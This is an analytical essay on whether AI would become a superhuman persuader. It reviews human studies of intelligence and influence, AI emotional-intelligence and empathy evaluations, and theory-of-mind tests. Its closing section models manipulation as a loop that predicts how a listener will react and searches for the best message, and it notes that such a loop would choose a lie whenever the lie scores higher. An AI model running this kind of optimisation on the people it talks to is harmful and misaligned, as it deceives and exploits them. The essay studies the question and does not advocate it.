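If Humphrey was right that human intelligence began as a way of handling other people, his argument would explain how minds adapted to social life came to do mathematics. An AI that is good at mathematics would need the reverse transfer, from mathematics to social life. Humphrey gives a reason to doubt that this would happen automatically, because he thinks human reasoning is still shaped by its social origin. For example, a gambler who keeps betting on red after repeated losses acts as if the roulette wheel will eventually respond to persistence, as a person might. A system trained only on proofs might make the reverse mistake and treat a listener as a fixed problem with a correct solution.

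Language models, however, also learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Dunbar found that people spend about 60% of their conversations on relationships and personal experiences. Books and web pages cover a different mix of topics, but they still contain a great deal about how people flatter, comfort and deceive one another. A model can learn from this without an evolutionary history of living in groups, so its training data probably matters more for its social skill than the reason human brains grew.

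If humans became intelligent mainly by finding food, that could strengthen the case that a superintelligence would be socially skilled, because some human social skill may be a by-product of abilities that evolved for something else. DeCasien (2017), in *Food for thought*, suggests that the intelligence needed for hunting and cooking may have come first and provided the basis for complex social skills. This is speculation, but the claim that social skill grows with general intelligence requires this kind of transfer.

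Herrmann's results instead fit Bostrom's view that social skill needs specialised circuitry, which a machine good at mathematics might lack. But the cultural intelligence hypothesis emphasises skills for learning from others, and a language model can absorb much of human culture from text without being able to follow anyone's gaze. It might therefore never need the social skills that a child needs to become intelligent. Whether it can influence people is a separate question, because copying a demonstration is very different from persuading someone.

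In the arms race that Humphrey described, people who were easily fooled would have lost food, mates and allies, so evolution should have favoured defences against manipulation as well as skill at it. We would then expect modern humans to have some epistemic vigilance, meaning mental checks on whom and what to believe. A persuader slightly more skilled than its rivals would therefore gain less than it would against listeners without such defences.

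But evolution would have matched those defences to human manipulators. Gazelles are fast because cheetahs chase them, but their speed is little help against a jeep. A machine that found approaches no human had tried could meet much less resistance. Other defences don't depend on matching the manipulator's skill. Someone who never lends money to strangers is safe from even a brilliant one, provided he keeps to the rule.

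## Whether more intelligent people have more influence

Psychologists have tested the scaling claim directly by checking whether people with higher intelligence scores are more likely to lead, charm their friends or get the better deal. They mostly find a weak positive link, but for some outcomes they find none, and in one study of leaders the link reversed at the highest scores.

### Leadership

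Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, combined the results of 151 samples, in which researchers had recorded either who emerged as a leader in a group or how effective existing leaders were. The average correlation between intelligence and leadership was 0.21, or 0.27 after correcting for samples with a narrower range of intelligence than the general population. Judge and colleagues concluded that the link is considerably weaker than psychologists had thought.

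Suppose a woman has an IQ of 145, three standard deviations above average. At *r* = 0.27, we would expect her to be 0.27 × 3 = 0.81 standard deviations above average in leadership, better than about 79% of people. Her IQ is still a weak predictor of how well she leads. If both traits follow a bell curve, she has a one in five chance of being a below-average leader. But her chance of being three standard deviations above average in leadership too is about 1.1%, roughly eight times the 0.13% chance for someone picked at random.

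Leadership was more closely correlated with perceived intelligence than with test scores, perhaps because people who admire a leader also assume that the leader is clever. The University of Florida's *In Picking Leaders, Intelligence Secondary To Personality, UF Study Shows* (2004) reports that nearly 95% of the studies used pencil-and-paper tests, so the difference probably had little effect on the overall figure.

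Personality predicts leadership about as well as intelligence does. DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) cite correlations of 0.16 to 0.24 between personality traits and leadership effectiveness, but note that researchers had studied the traits and intelligence separately, so it was unclear whether the two had independent effects. Timothy Judge told the University of Florida that Bill Clinton and Ronald Reagan were charismatic partly "because both were extroverts".

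Extraversion seems to depend little on intelligence. According to *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?*, only two of the five broad personality traits are reliably linked to high intelligence. Intelligent people tend to be more open to new experiences (*r* between 0.25 and 0.33) and slightly less neurotic. In *Character strengths and fluid intelligence*, Kretzschmar, Wagner and colleagues found that, of the positive traits they studied, only love of learning was consistently linked to the ability to reason about new problems, and the link was small.

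This counts against the scaling claim, because it means some of what makes people good leaders doesn't come with intelligence. It is much weaker evidence against the superhuman claim, because developers can train a chatbot to be outgoing whether or not it is good at mathematics, while a shy genius can't easily become outgoing.

### Leaders who are too clever for their group

Influence may rise with intelligence only up to a point, which an average correlation can hide. In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that leaders lose influence if they are much more intelligent than the people they lead. Followers may find such leaders remote and may not understand their solutions or vocabulary.

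In the simplest version of his theory that includes rivals, people can follow a leader who is up to 16 IQ points (one standard deviation on his scale) more intelligent than they are. Anyone more intelligent than the leader is a potential critic. The leader's influence depends on the share of the group that can follow, minus the share that can criticise. If the leader is *z* standard deviations above the group's average and Φ(*z*) is the share of the group below that level, then:

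influence = [Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1)] − [1 − Φ(*z*)]

This peaks at *z* = 0.5 + ln 2, or about 1.19. In a group with an average IQ of 100, the best IQ for a leader is therefore about 119.

| Leader's IQ | Less intelligent but able to follow | More intelligent than the leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 50% | −16 |
| 116 | 34% | 16% | +18 |
| 119 | 31% | 12% | +19 |
| 132 | 14% | 2% | +11 |
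| 148 | 2% | 0.1% | +2 |

In *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2017), Antonakis, House and Simonton tested the theory on middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. They collected ratings of 379 managers from subordinates, colleagues and bosses, with about eight raters per manager, and had intelligence scores for 171 of the managers. They estimated the subordinates' average IQ at about 106, so they expected ratings to peak for managers with an IQ of about 124.

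Managers' ratings peaked at an IQ of about 120, within sampling error of the prediction. Ratings rose with intelligence up to that point, with a strong relationship near 106, and fell above it. After allowing for personality, age, sex, company and country, Antonakis and colleagues found the same curve for most of the styles that people associate with good leaders, such as inspiring others and setting a strategy.

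There is little evidence for the downward part of the curve. The managers' scores roughly followed a bell curve, which implies that only about ten of the 171 had an IQ above 130. The way companies choose managers could also produce a fall. If they promote some people for brilliance and others for skill with people, many of the most brilliant managers will have got the job despite being awkward. More intelligent managers would then tend to have less social skill, even if the two were unrelated in everyone else.

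Even if the curve is real for people, it may not apply to AI. The theory assumes that leaders don't simplify what they say, because that could sound condescending to some followers and unsophisticated to others. Antonakis and colleagues note that if leaders could simplify their message without losing anyone's respect, they would no longer lose influence by being hard to understand. More intelligence would then never reduce influence, though each extra point would add less. A chatbot talking to one person at a time can explain the same idea differently to a physicist and a child, while a manager addressing a department has to choose one level for everybody.

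### Holding office

Antonakis and colleagues measured what people thought of their managers, which may differ from how well the managers performed. The researchers think intelligence matters more for objective results and in senior posts, and cite Simonton's research on American presidents, whose estimated intelligence correlated at 0.55 with historians' ratings of their performance. That is roughly twice the corrected correlation for leadership in general.

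But the most brilliant presidents won office by the narrowest margins. A psychologist quoted in the paper concluded cynically in 1969 that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". Antonakis and colleagues think voters respond to incumbency, the economy and charisma, and hardly select for intelligence.

There have been only about 40 presidents, and most of them never took an intelligence test. A historian who admires a president's record may also think him more clever. Even if the correlation of 0.55 is accurate, it concerns governing, which takes a lot of analysis and judgement as well as persuasion. Election margins are closer to a measure of popular appeal, and presidents rated more intelligent tended to win by smaller margins.

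People in the top 1% of intelligence are heavily overrepresented among the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, the largest American firms by revenue. But high test scores help people get into the universities and first jobs that large companies recruit from, so intelligence could help someone become a chief executive without making them more persuasive.

### Charisma

Quick thinking may matter more for charisma than IQ does. The Association for Psychological Science's *Quick Thinkers Are Charismatic* describes two studies by the psychologist William von Hippel and colleagues, with 417 participants in total. Participants took tests of intelligence and personality, then answered 30 easy questions, such as naming a precious gem, as fast as they could. Some also did timed tasks that involved locating a dot or identifying a pattern. Each participant's friends rated how charismatic, funny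 and quick-witted the participant was.

Participants who thought faster were rated more charismatic, even after the researchers controlled for intelligence and personality. Von Hippel had expected speed to matter less than IQ but found the opposite. He suggests that speed helps people consider many possible responses before they have to reply. It may also help them hide an inappropriate reaction or make a joke on the spot.

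The friends' ratings included quick-wittedness, so part of the link may be close to true by definition. Mental speed also seems to help people impress others more than understand them. It didn't predict other social skills, such as handling conflict or interpreting feelings, although the researchers had expected it to.

This finding doesn't separate charisma from cognition, because mental speed is one of the broad cognitive abilities under *g*. It also suggests that machines could have an advantage over people, because a language model can draft and compare several replies while a person is still thinking of one. People give less credit for a fast reply in a typed conversation, but the model still benefits from comparing alternatives.

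### Negotiation

Negotiations give researchers a result in money or points, rather than someone's opinion. In *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation*, Barry and Friedman had 184 pairs of graduate management students haggle over the price of an industrial commodity. The seller could accept no less than $10 a unit and the buyer could pay no more than $35, and any gain for one side was an equal loss for the other. Barry and Friedman measured intelligence by scores on the GMAT, a business school admission test.

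Intelligence made almost no difference to how much money the students won. The correlation was 0.09 for buyers and 0.02 for sellers, neither distinguishable from zero. Extraversion was a disadvantage, because outgoing students let the other side's first offer influence their reply. The average price was about $18 when an outgoing seller faced a reserved buyer, and about $23 when a reserved seller faced an outgoing buyer.

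In a second study, both sides could gain by finding a good arrangement, and the more intelligent students reached clearly better joint results. The task resembles a puzzle, since the negotiators have to work out what each side values and find a trade. In the haggling, by contrast, intelligence didn't help people take more from an opponent.

Schlegel, Mehu and colleagues (2017), in *Sense and sensibility*, compared general reasoning with skill at reading emotions. They paired 130 people to negotiate eight issues in a job contract and paid them according to the points they earned. The participants also took a reasoning test and watched 83 short clips of actors, choosing which of 14 emotions each actor was expressing.

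Scores on the reasoning test didn't predict how many points negotiators earned, either individually or as a pair. When the person playing the recruiter was good at recognising emotions, the pair earned more points together, but the benefit went to the other negotiator. Negotiators who read emotions well also tended to come across as more cooperative and likeable. They seem to have noticed what the other person wanted and given it to them.

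Elfenbein, Foo and colleagues, in *Reading your counterpart*, found that the same skill could also benefit the person who had it. Among participants in Singapore who played sellers, those who were better at recognising facial expressions created more value and claimed a larger share for themselves. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that these participants, who were negotiating as part of a management class, may have cared more about winning. If so, whom the skill benefits depends partly on what the person using it wants, and a machine that was good at reading people could use the skill for or against the listener.

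The sample of 130 people was too small to detect weak effects reliably, and most of the correlations discussed so far are weak. In a more informative meta-analysis, *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013) tested and rejected the old consensus that individual traits hardly affect negotiations. Intelligence, emotional intelligence and many personality traits helped predict negotiation outcomes, and the effects were larger in the field than in the laboratory. Sharma (2015), in *The Role of Affect, Personality, and Intelligence in Negotiation*, later found that assertiveness and compassion predicted outcomes after controlling for intelligence.

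Sharma and colleagues showed that these traits have an effect, but not that the effect is large. Elfenbein (2021), in *Individual differences in negotiation*, calls the effects of individual differences relatively weak and argues that researchers need to study both negotiators together. If one side has no room to compromise, a brilliant negotiator on the other side will do no better than a dull one.

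A willingness to manipulate people doesn't reliably bring success either. Psychologists use the term *Machiavellianism* for a cynical, calculating attitude to other people. Barry and Friedman describe early experiments in which people with this attitude competed harder. In later studies of negotiation outcomes, one researcher found that they did better, and another pair found that they did worse. Machiavellianism is a disposition rather than a skill, so these results show little about how much skilled manipulation could achieve.

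### Emotional intelligence as a part of general intelligence

If social skill were a separate ability, people's scores on tests of emotional intelligence would be unrelated to their scores on other mental tests. Whether the scores are related depends on the kind of emotional intelligence test. Some are questionnaires that ask people to describe their own emotional habits, and these mostly measure personality. *Ability-based* tests ask people to solve problems, such as naming the emotion in a face or judging which action would calm someone down.

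Schlegel and colleagues, citing 2014 research by Carolyn MacCann and others, say that ability-based emotional intelligence correlates substantially with general mental ability. In their own sample, the correlations were low to moderate. We would expect this if emotional intelligence were another of the broad abilities under *g*. These abilities correlate with one another, but each also varies independently, so a person can have an excellent memory and still think slowly.

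On this view, both sides of the dispute about AI are partly right. Emotional intelligence is part of general intelligence, and people with more of one tend to have more of the other. But the part of emotional intelligence that is separate from reasoning can also matter. In the job negotiation, the ability to recognise emotions predicted results that the reasoning test didn't.

The tests have weaknesses. The most widely used one, the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, gives the most credit for the answer that most people choose. Someone who noticed a feeling that everyone else had missed would lose marks, so the test cannot show whether a person or machine understands emotions better than ordinary people do. The video test avoids this problem because the right answer is the emotion the actor was told to portray, although skill at recognising acted emotions may not carry over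 fully to real ones.

### Narrow samples and noisy results

Weak correlations may partly reflect how researchers choose their participants. Managers and business students have mostly passed several tests of ability already, so they vary less in intelligence than the public does. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. Similarly, height matters a lot in basketball, but it correlates only loosely with success among professional players because all of them are tall.

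If *u* is the general population's spread in intelligence divided by the sample's, the usual correction is:

corrected *r* = *ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²)

The students in the haggling study averaged about 600 on the GMAT, compared with about 500 for everyone who takes the test. If intelligence varies twice as much in the population as it did among these students, the correlation would rise from 0.09 to about 0.18 for buyers and from 0.02 to 0.04 for sellers.

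Range restriction therefore explains some of the weakness, but not most. The 0.27 figure for leadership already includes this correction. The correction formula also assumes a linear relationship, which is wrong if Antonakis and colleagues are right about the peak.

The outcomes are also unreliable, because a single negotiation, like a single hand of poker, is a poor measure of skill. A study that followed people through hundreds of deals might find a much stronger link with intelligence. Alternatively, people may differ only slightly in how persuasive they are, in which case neither intelligence nor any other trait could explain large differences between them.

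### Extrapolating from people to machines

Even a perfect measurement of the correlation between intelligence and influence among people wouldn't be enough to predict how much influence a machine would have. A correlation depends on how much the people in the sample differ in intelligence, as well as on how much influence each extra point adds.

If a thousand commuters drive the same ten miles in similar family cars, engine power will hardly correlate with journey time, because traffic and departure time matter far more. But someone who walks will take hours longer than any of them. The correlation among the drivers is weak because their cars are so similar, so it doesn't show that engines don't matter.

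Differences in intelligence between species can matter a great deal, however weakly IQ predicts success among humans. A chimpanzee, for example, would fail as a politician. If a machine's intelligence exceeded ours by as much as ours exceeds a chimpanzee's, even a modest benefit from each extra unit of intelligence could add up to a vast advantage in influence. Someone can therefore accept every correlation in this section and still expect machines to become superhuman manipulators.

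But the example also shows why we can't assume that the advantage keeps growing above human intelligence. If the chimpanzee's main disadvantage is its lack of language, a machine that already has language can't gain that advantage again. Human listeners could also limit a persuader, if a good human speaker can already talk people into most of what they can be talked into.

Nobody can place the machine on the human IQ scale, either. Psychologists define IQ by how a person compares with other people, so a score of 145 means doing better than about 99.9% of them. With eight billion people alive, the highest possible score is a little below 200. If we extend the straight line from the leadership studies, we would expect a person to be three standard deviations above average as a leader only at an IQ of about 267. No person could have that score, and it has no clear meaning for a computer.

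Existing machines aren't like people with extra *g*. GPT-5 is excellent at mathematics but forms no new long-term memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a healthy human. The correlations among people come from minds whose abilities developed together, in similar brains and over similar childhoods. Training can improve one ability in a machine and leave another unchanged.

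## How well AI reads emotions and expresses empathy

An AI can excel at one task and fail at another, so researchers have to test its social skill directly. They have mostly tested whether language models can work out what people feel or believe, and whether they can write something that a distressed person would want to read. On these tests, the models now do both better than most people. But researchers have seldom compared them with highly skilled humans, or observed them dealing with a real person for more than a few minutes.

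### Emotional intelligence tests

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave six models five tests that psychologists use on people. The models were ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, and each took every test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies.

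| What the test-taker has to do | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best way for someone to deal with an upsetting situation | 78% | 52% |
| Name the emotion a situation would cause, or the cause of an emotion | 78% | 60% |
| Name the two emotions in a longer story | 85% | 67% |
| Choose helpful thoughts for managing your own emotions at work | 86% | 56% |
| Choose how to respond to someone else's emotions at work | 75% | 45% |

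Some items are easy. If an unpleasant supervisor leaves, the employee most likely feels relief, rather than hope or regret. Others take more thought. In one, you have just finished an important project, your boss complains that you neglected your other work, and you are irritated. You have to pick two of these four thoughts:

- I should have organised myself better and kept all the projects going.
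- Bosses are never completely satisfied, and I have to accept that.
- The client was delighted with the project.
- My boss always treats me unfairly, and I may have to quit.

The test classifies each thought as a helpful or harmful way of managing emotion. The second (acceptance) and third (positive refocusing) are helpful, and picking both earns a full point. The first (self-blame) and fourth (blaming someone else) are harmful, and each costs half a point. To do well, you have to notice that the question is about calming down and not about who is right, so self-blame loses points even if you really were badly organised.

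A person's answer is supposed to reflect how they handle irritation. A model has no boss, so its answer shows only that it can identify the thoughts psychologists recommend.

The people in the comparison were mostly students, with some university staff and online workers, so the models beat ordinary people rather than experts. If human scores follow a bell curve, about one person in six would beat the models' average at naming the two emotions in a story, about one in twelve at naming the emotion a situation would cause, and almost no one at choosing helpful thoughts.

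Models may also have seen the tests during training, since the items for the first three tests in the table are publicly available. If the models had simply memorised the answers, we would expect their biggest leads on those three tests. Instead, they led by 18 to 26 points on those tests and by 30 points on the test of managing your own emotions, whose items are under copyright. This is only a rough check, because copyrighted material can end up in training data too.

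Schlegel and colleagues then had ChatGPT-4 write new items for all five tests, after giving it the correct answers to the original items it had missed. Human raters found that 88% of the 105 new scenarios weren't very similar to any of the originals. On average, the 467 people who took both versions of a test got 63% of the new items right and 62% of the old ones. But one new test was far too easy, with 93% correct against 69% on the original, and another was much harder than its original. Even so, ChatGPT-4 needed more than a remembered answer key to write workable questions with plausible wrong answers.

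The results only partly fit the idea that emotional skill rises with general ability. ChatGPT-o1, a model specialised for reasoning, tied for the best average at 84%. But it scored 74% on responding to other people's emotions, below the older ChatGPT-4's 82%.

### Ratings of written replies

Other studies have compared full replies written by AI and by humans to people with problems. The best-known early example, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), compared ChatGPT's replies to 195 medical questions from Reddit with the replies verified physicians had posted there. Health professionals who didn't know which replies were which rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

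The physicians were volunteers whose replies averaged 52 words, while ChatGPT's averaged 211. When someone asked about getting bleach in their eye, the physician said they would probably be fine, told them to flush it and gave the number for poison control. ChatGPT began by saying it was sorry and wrote three paragraphs. ChatGPT scored higher even than the physicians who wrote the longest replies. But the judges were all co-authors of the paper, and the physicians didn't know their replies would be graded for empathy.

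*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared AI with stronger human competitors. Its 556 participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from a person and one from GPT-4. In two experiments, the human writers were the five most compassionate of ten people recruited online. In the other two, they were five volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. Readers who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's replies 0.83 points higher than the volunteers' on a five-point scale of compassion, and preferred them 74% of the time.

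However, the crisis-line volunteers had trained to help people over the telephone, and readers found their written replies no more compassionate than those of the people recruited online. Perhaps the training adds little to a short written reply, or readers can't see what it adds. Either way, beating the volunteers at this task is much less impressive for an AI than beating them on the phone would be.

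The same problem affects newer work. In *Empathy on Demand* (Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand, 2026), 431 people read an abusive online message and rated supportive replies to it. GPT-4o averaged 5.25 for acknowledging the victim's emotions, compared with 4.07 for mental health professionals and 4.38 for people with no training. That the professionals scored lower than untrained people suggests the rating doesn't measure professional skill.

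*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2026) pooled 13 healthcare studies and found that ChatGPT's replies scored an average of 0.87 standard deviations higher for empathy than professionals' replies. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen ChatGPT reply would outscore a randomly chosen professional's reply about 73% of the time. The advantage was 0.51 for GPT-3.5 alone, so GPT-4 probably did better, although the two models faced different questions and judges. None of the judges had asked the questions themselves, and nearly all the studies used unvalidated rating scales.

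A comparison with newer models gave similar results. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated replies from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as more empathetic than physicians' replies on Reddit, with Gemini rated higher than GPT-5.

AI doesn't always score higher than people for empathy. Dermatologists scored higher than AI in two of the studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared explanations of end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. Health professionals gave high marks for empathy to 43% of the explanations that physicians wrote alone and 42% of those that AI wrote alone. When physicians revised the AI's drafts, the figure rose to 85%.

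### Why readers like the replies

Length explains some of the AI's advantage, but probably not most of it. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) hired people with a background in psychology to answer 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. The hired writers' answers averaged 234 words, as long as GPT-4 Turbo's and far longer than those of Meta's Llama 3.1, which averaged 147. Readers still rated both models as more empathetic than the human writers.

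Gueorguieva and colleagues then labelled each part of each reply by its function. The models nearly always began by paraphrasing the person's problem and saying that their feelings made sense, then moved on to advice and information. A single template following this pattern matched 83–90% of the models' replies, and 60–83% of those from a second set of models. Human replies varied much more. People sometimes described a similar experience of their own, which the models in the first set never did, and were more likely to ask a question.

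A model can comfort many people with a good template, without much insight into any of them. "It makes sense that you're exhausted" suits a new parent, a nurse and someone going through a divorce. High ratings therefore show that models choose words well, but are weaker evidence that they read individuals well. Someone who talks to the same chatbot every day might also tire of the template.

Readers tend to mistake a warm style for understanding. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) reports experiments that varied how warmly a model wrote. People who got the warmer style thought the model better understood what they were thinking and feeling.

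In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Mark Thornton compares the models' success to a result from a 1906 livestock fair, where the statistician Francis Galton found that the average of hundreds of guesses at an animal's weight was better than most of the individual guesses. Thornton thinks language models similarly combine millions of human attempts at comfort, so the individual mistakes cancel out. This would explain why models write better than most people, but it gives no reason to expect them to go far beyond the best human writing. Developers might still get further by training models on readers' ratings.

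### What another person believes

A manipulator has to keep track of what other people believe, especially when those beliefs are wrong. Psychologists test this part of theory of mind with false-belief stories. In one, a bag is full of popcorn but is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. To say what Sam thinks is in the bag, you have to set aside what you know, which young children often fail to do.

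In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that models such as GPT-3.5 could pass tests like this without being trained to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI research, describes the debate he started over whether theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of learning language. The cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman soon showed that trivial changes to the stories made the models fail. For example, when the bag was transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam expected chocolate. It seemed to have learned how such stories usually go. In 2024 Kosinski reported that newer models did better.

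Researchers have since built harder tests. One, ExploreToM, uses a program to search for stories that models get wrong. According to the survey, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 scored only slightly above chance on these stories. The scores are low partly because the stories were chosen to be hard for models, so they don't show how the models would do on ordinary stories. To build another test, ToMATO, researchers had models play characters and write down each character's thoughts before each line of dialogue. Even strong models did worse than people at inferring those thoughts, particularly false beliefs.

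A persuader also has to use what it infers. In 2024 Yuling Gu and colleagues tested this with a set of stories called SimpleToM. They found that models could usually infer what a character knew, but often failed to use that inference to predict what the character would do.

These scores probably understate what current systems can do, because most come from 2024 models and the best models of late 2026 reason far better. But they do show that GPT-4o, though very capable for its time, hadn't acquired a robust theory of mind along with its other abilities. Training on ExploreToM's stories raised accuracy by about 27 points, so developers may be able to add the missing skill, though a model trained this way could be learning the quirks of the stories instead.

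### Live conversation, voice and video

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person an AI or human partner for a five-minute text chat. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The human listeners were other participants, who had the same instructions as the AI to be supportive.

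People rated the AI as more empathetic than the human listeners only if they had wanted to talk to an AI. Those who had wanted a human rated the two about equally. A language model that scored the transcripts found the AI just as empathetic with both groups, so the difference seems to have come from the people rating the AI rather than from how it responded. Participants knew whether they were talking to an AI or a human, which tends to lower ratings of AI. But the human listeners were untrained strangers, so even if the AI had clearly outscored them, that would have shown little about how it compares with a good therapist.

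Ratings of longer conversations are hard to interpret too. For *SENSE-7* (2025), people rated seven aspects of a chatbot's empathy, turn by turn, in 695 conversations. The seven ratings were almost perfectly correlated, which suggests that people were giving an overall impression. Overall empathy ratings also correlated at 0.62 with whether the chatbot had succeeded at the task. Perhaps empathetic chatbots are more helpful, but people may also give higher empathy ratings to a chatbot that has just solved their problem.

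There is much less evidence about voice and video. Schlegel and colleagues cite a 2018 article for the claim that software can recognise emotions from video and audio about as accurately as people can. They didn't test this in the six language models, although one of the tests they drew on has a part about nonverbal cues. In one hospital study that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, patients talked aloud with a chatbot, but the judges read only a transcript. None of this shows whether an AI can notice that someone has paused for too long or said "I'm fine" in a flat voice.

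### Understanding people and moving them

Rating a chatbot's reply for empathy doesn't show whether the reply changes what someone does. For example, a man may be so ashamed of his debts that he has stopped opening letters from the bank. A chatbot may recognise his shame and reply so kindly that he feels better, without getting him to open the letters. A blunt notice from a debt collector may get him to pay that afternoon, even though whoever wrote it knows nothing about him.

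Understanding someone often makes it easier to influence them, because it shows which arguments to avoid and when to stop talking. But it may benefit the other person instead, as it did in the job negotiations described earlier.

Shi and colleagues found that 70% of people who had chatted with the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger the next time they wanted to share something emotional, compared with 46% of those who had chatted with a person. In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people were asked to talk to ChatGPT every day for 28 days, by text or voice. Their preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only if the conversations were personal.

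An AI that people want to confide in learns more about them and has more chances to influence them. The participants became more willing to talk to an AI, but that is very different from letting it change their minds about politics or money.

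## Manipulation as prediction and search

On one view, persuasion is a matter of prediction and search, so a machine that models people better will also manipulate them better. To get a man who is ashamed of his debts to open his letters from the bank, for example, a chatbot could draft twenty messages, predict how he would react to each, and send the most promising one. This argument supports the claim that social and manipulative skill grows with general intelligence, and it doesn't assume any special gift for charm.

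### The argument as an algorithm

The persuader repeats five steps:

1. Model the listener, using what he has said and how similar people have behaved.
2. Generate candidate messages.
3. Score each one by predicting how he would respond.
4. Send the message with the highest score.
5. Update the model by comparing his response with the prediction.

If *f*(*x*, *m*) is the predicted response of listener *x* to message *m*, the persuader sends

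*m*\* = arg max *f*(*x*, *m*)

where "arg max" means the message that makes the predicted response as large as possible.

Under this procedure, if *f* measures only whether the man opens his letters, the persuader will send a lie whenever it scores higher than the truth.

People do something similar when they rehearse an awkward phone call, though with far fewer candidates. Developers can also build the scoring into the model by training it to pick its most persuasive reply.

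### How much search adds

Suppose that the true effects of the candidate messages follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and that the persuader's predictions correlate with the true effects at *r*. A message whose predicted effect is *z* standard deviations above average will then have a true effect that is, on average, *r* × *z* × *s* above average. If *E*(*n*) is the expected value of the highest of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve, then:

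expected gain = *r* × *s* × *E*(*n*)

The gain is over a message picked at random from the same candidates. With *s* = 1 percentage point, it comes to:

| Candidates (*n*) | *E*(*n*) | Gain if *r* = 0.3 | Gain if *r* = 0.6 | Gain if *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.5 pp | 1.0 pp | 1.6 pp |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 pp | 1.5 pp | 2.5 pp |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.2 pp | 2.3 pp | 3.9 pp |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.5 pp | 2.9 pp | 4.9 pp |

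Searching more candidates without improving the predictions increases the effect slowly. At *r* = 0.3, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 takes a hundred times as much work and adds about 0.4 points. With 100 candidates, doubling the accuracy of the predictions to *r* = 0.6 adds 0.75 points. Accuracy can't rise above *r* = 1, and once it reaches that limit, only a wider spread of effects would help much.

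A persuader who trusts the scores will also overestimate the effect of the message they choose. If the predictions vary as widely as the true effects and *r* = 0.3, the top-scoring message out of 100 will look 2.5 points better than average but be only 0.75 points better. Some messages score high because they are good and others because the model overestimates them, and a larger search finds more of both.

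A more intelligent machine could improve any of the three quantities by writing more candidates, predicting their effects better, or writing messages that differ more in how well they work. Writing more candidates helps least, so the argument depends mostly on the other two.

### The spread among real advertisements

Political campaigns have incidentally measured *s*. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which Democratic or left-leaning American campaigns tested their own video advertisements. The archive covers 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. It includes every relevant test that one company ran in two election cycles, so the campaigns couldn't leave out unsuccessful ones.

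The next table shows the formula's results for a persuader choosing from 100 advertisements, using the averages and spreads that Hewitt and colleagues found. "Downballot" means races for offices below the presidency.

| Elections | Average effect on vote choice | Spread (*s*) | Best of 100, *r* = 0.3 | Best of 100, *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 downballot | 2.3 pp | 1.5 pp | 3.4 pp | 6.1 pp |
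| 2020 downballot | 1.2 pp | 0.5 pp | 1.6 pp | 2.5 pp |
| 2020 presidential | 0.8 pp | 0.3 pp | 1.0 pp | 1.6 pp |

Even with perfect predictions, the chosen advertisement in the presidential race would shift vote choice by only 1.6 points, though that is twice the average effect. Respondents gave their answers immediately after watching.

Human theories of persuasion predict these effects poorly. Research assistants coded each advertisement for features that scholars and campaign consultants consider important, such as tone, messenger and whether it stirred up anger. Together, the main features explained between 0% and 32% of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the election, and features that seemed to work in 2018 often failed in 2020. Only one of 39 comparisons across elections gave a consistent result, which was that pushier advertisements made viewers like the candidate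 more in both sets of 2020 races. Those advertisements didn't reliably win more votes.

Campaigns can get around this by testing advertisements on real people. In simulations by Hewitt and colleagues, a campaign with $5 million to spend gained about 15,000 votes from testing, beyond the 25,000 it would have won at the usual estimate of $200 per vote. It did best by spending 10–13% of its media budget on producing and testing alternatives. The simulations assume that all the effects shrink by the same proportion outside the survey, which is hard to check. If they are roughly right, even a small search is well worth paying for when millions of people will see the result.

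### Tailoring the message to the listener

A campaign that tests advertisements finds the one that works best on average. The argument from prediction promises more, since a persuader who knows the listener should be able to find the message that works best on *him*. The effect of a message on one person has two parts:

effect of *m* on *x* = average effect of *m* + extra effect of *m* on people like *x*

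Personalisation exploits only the differences in how people respond to messages. If everybody responds to the same messages in much the same way, even a perfect profile of the listener adds little.

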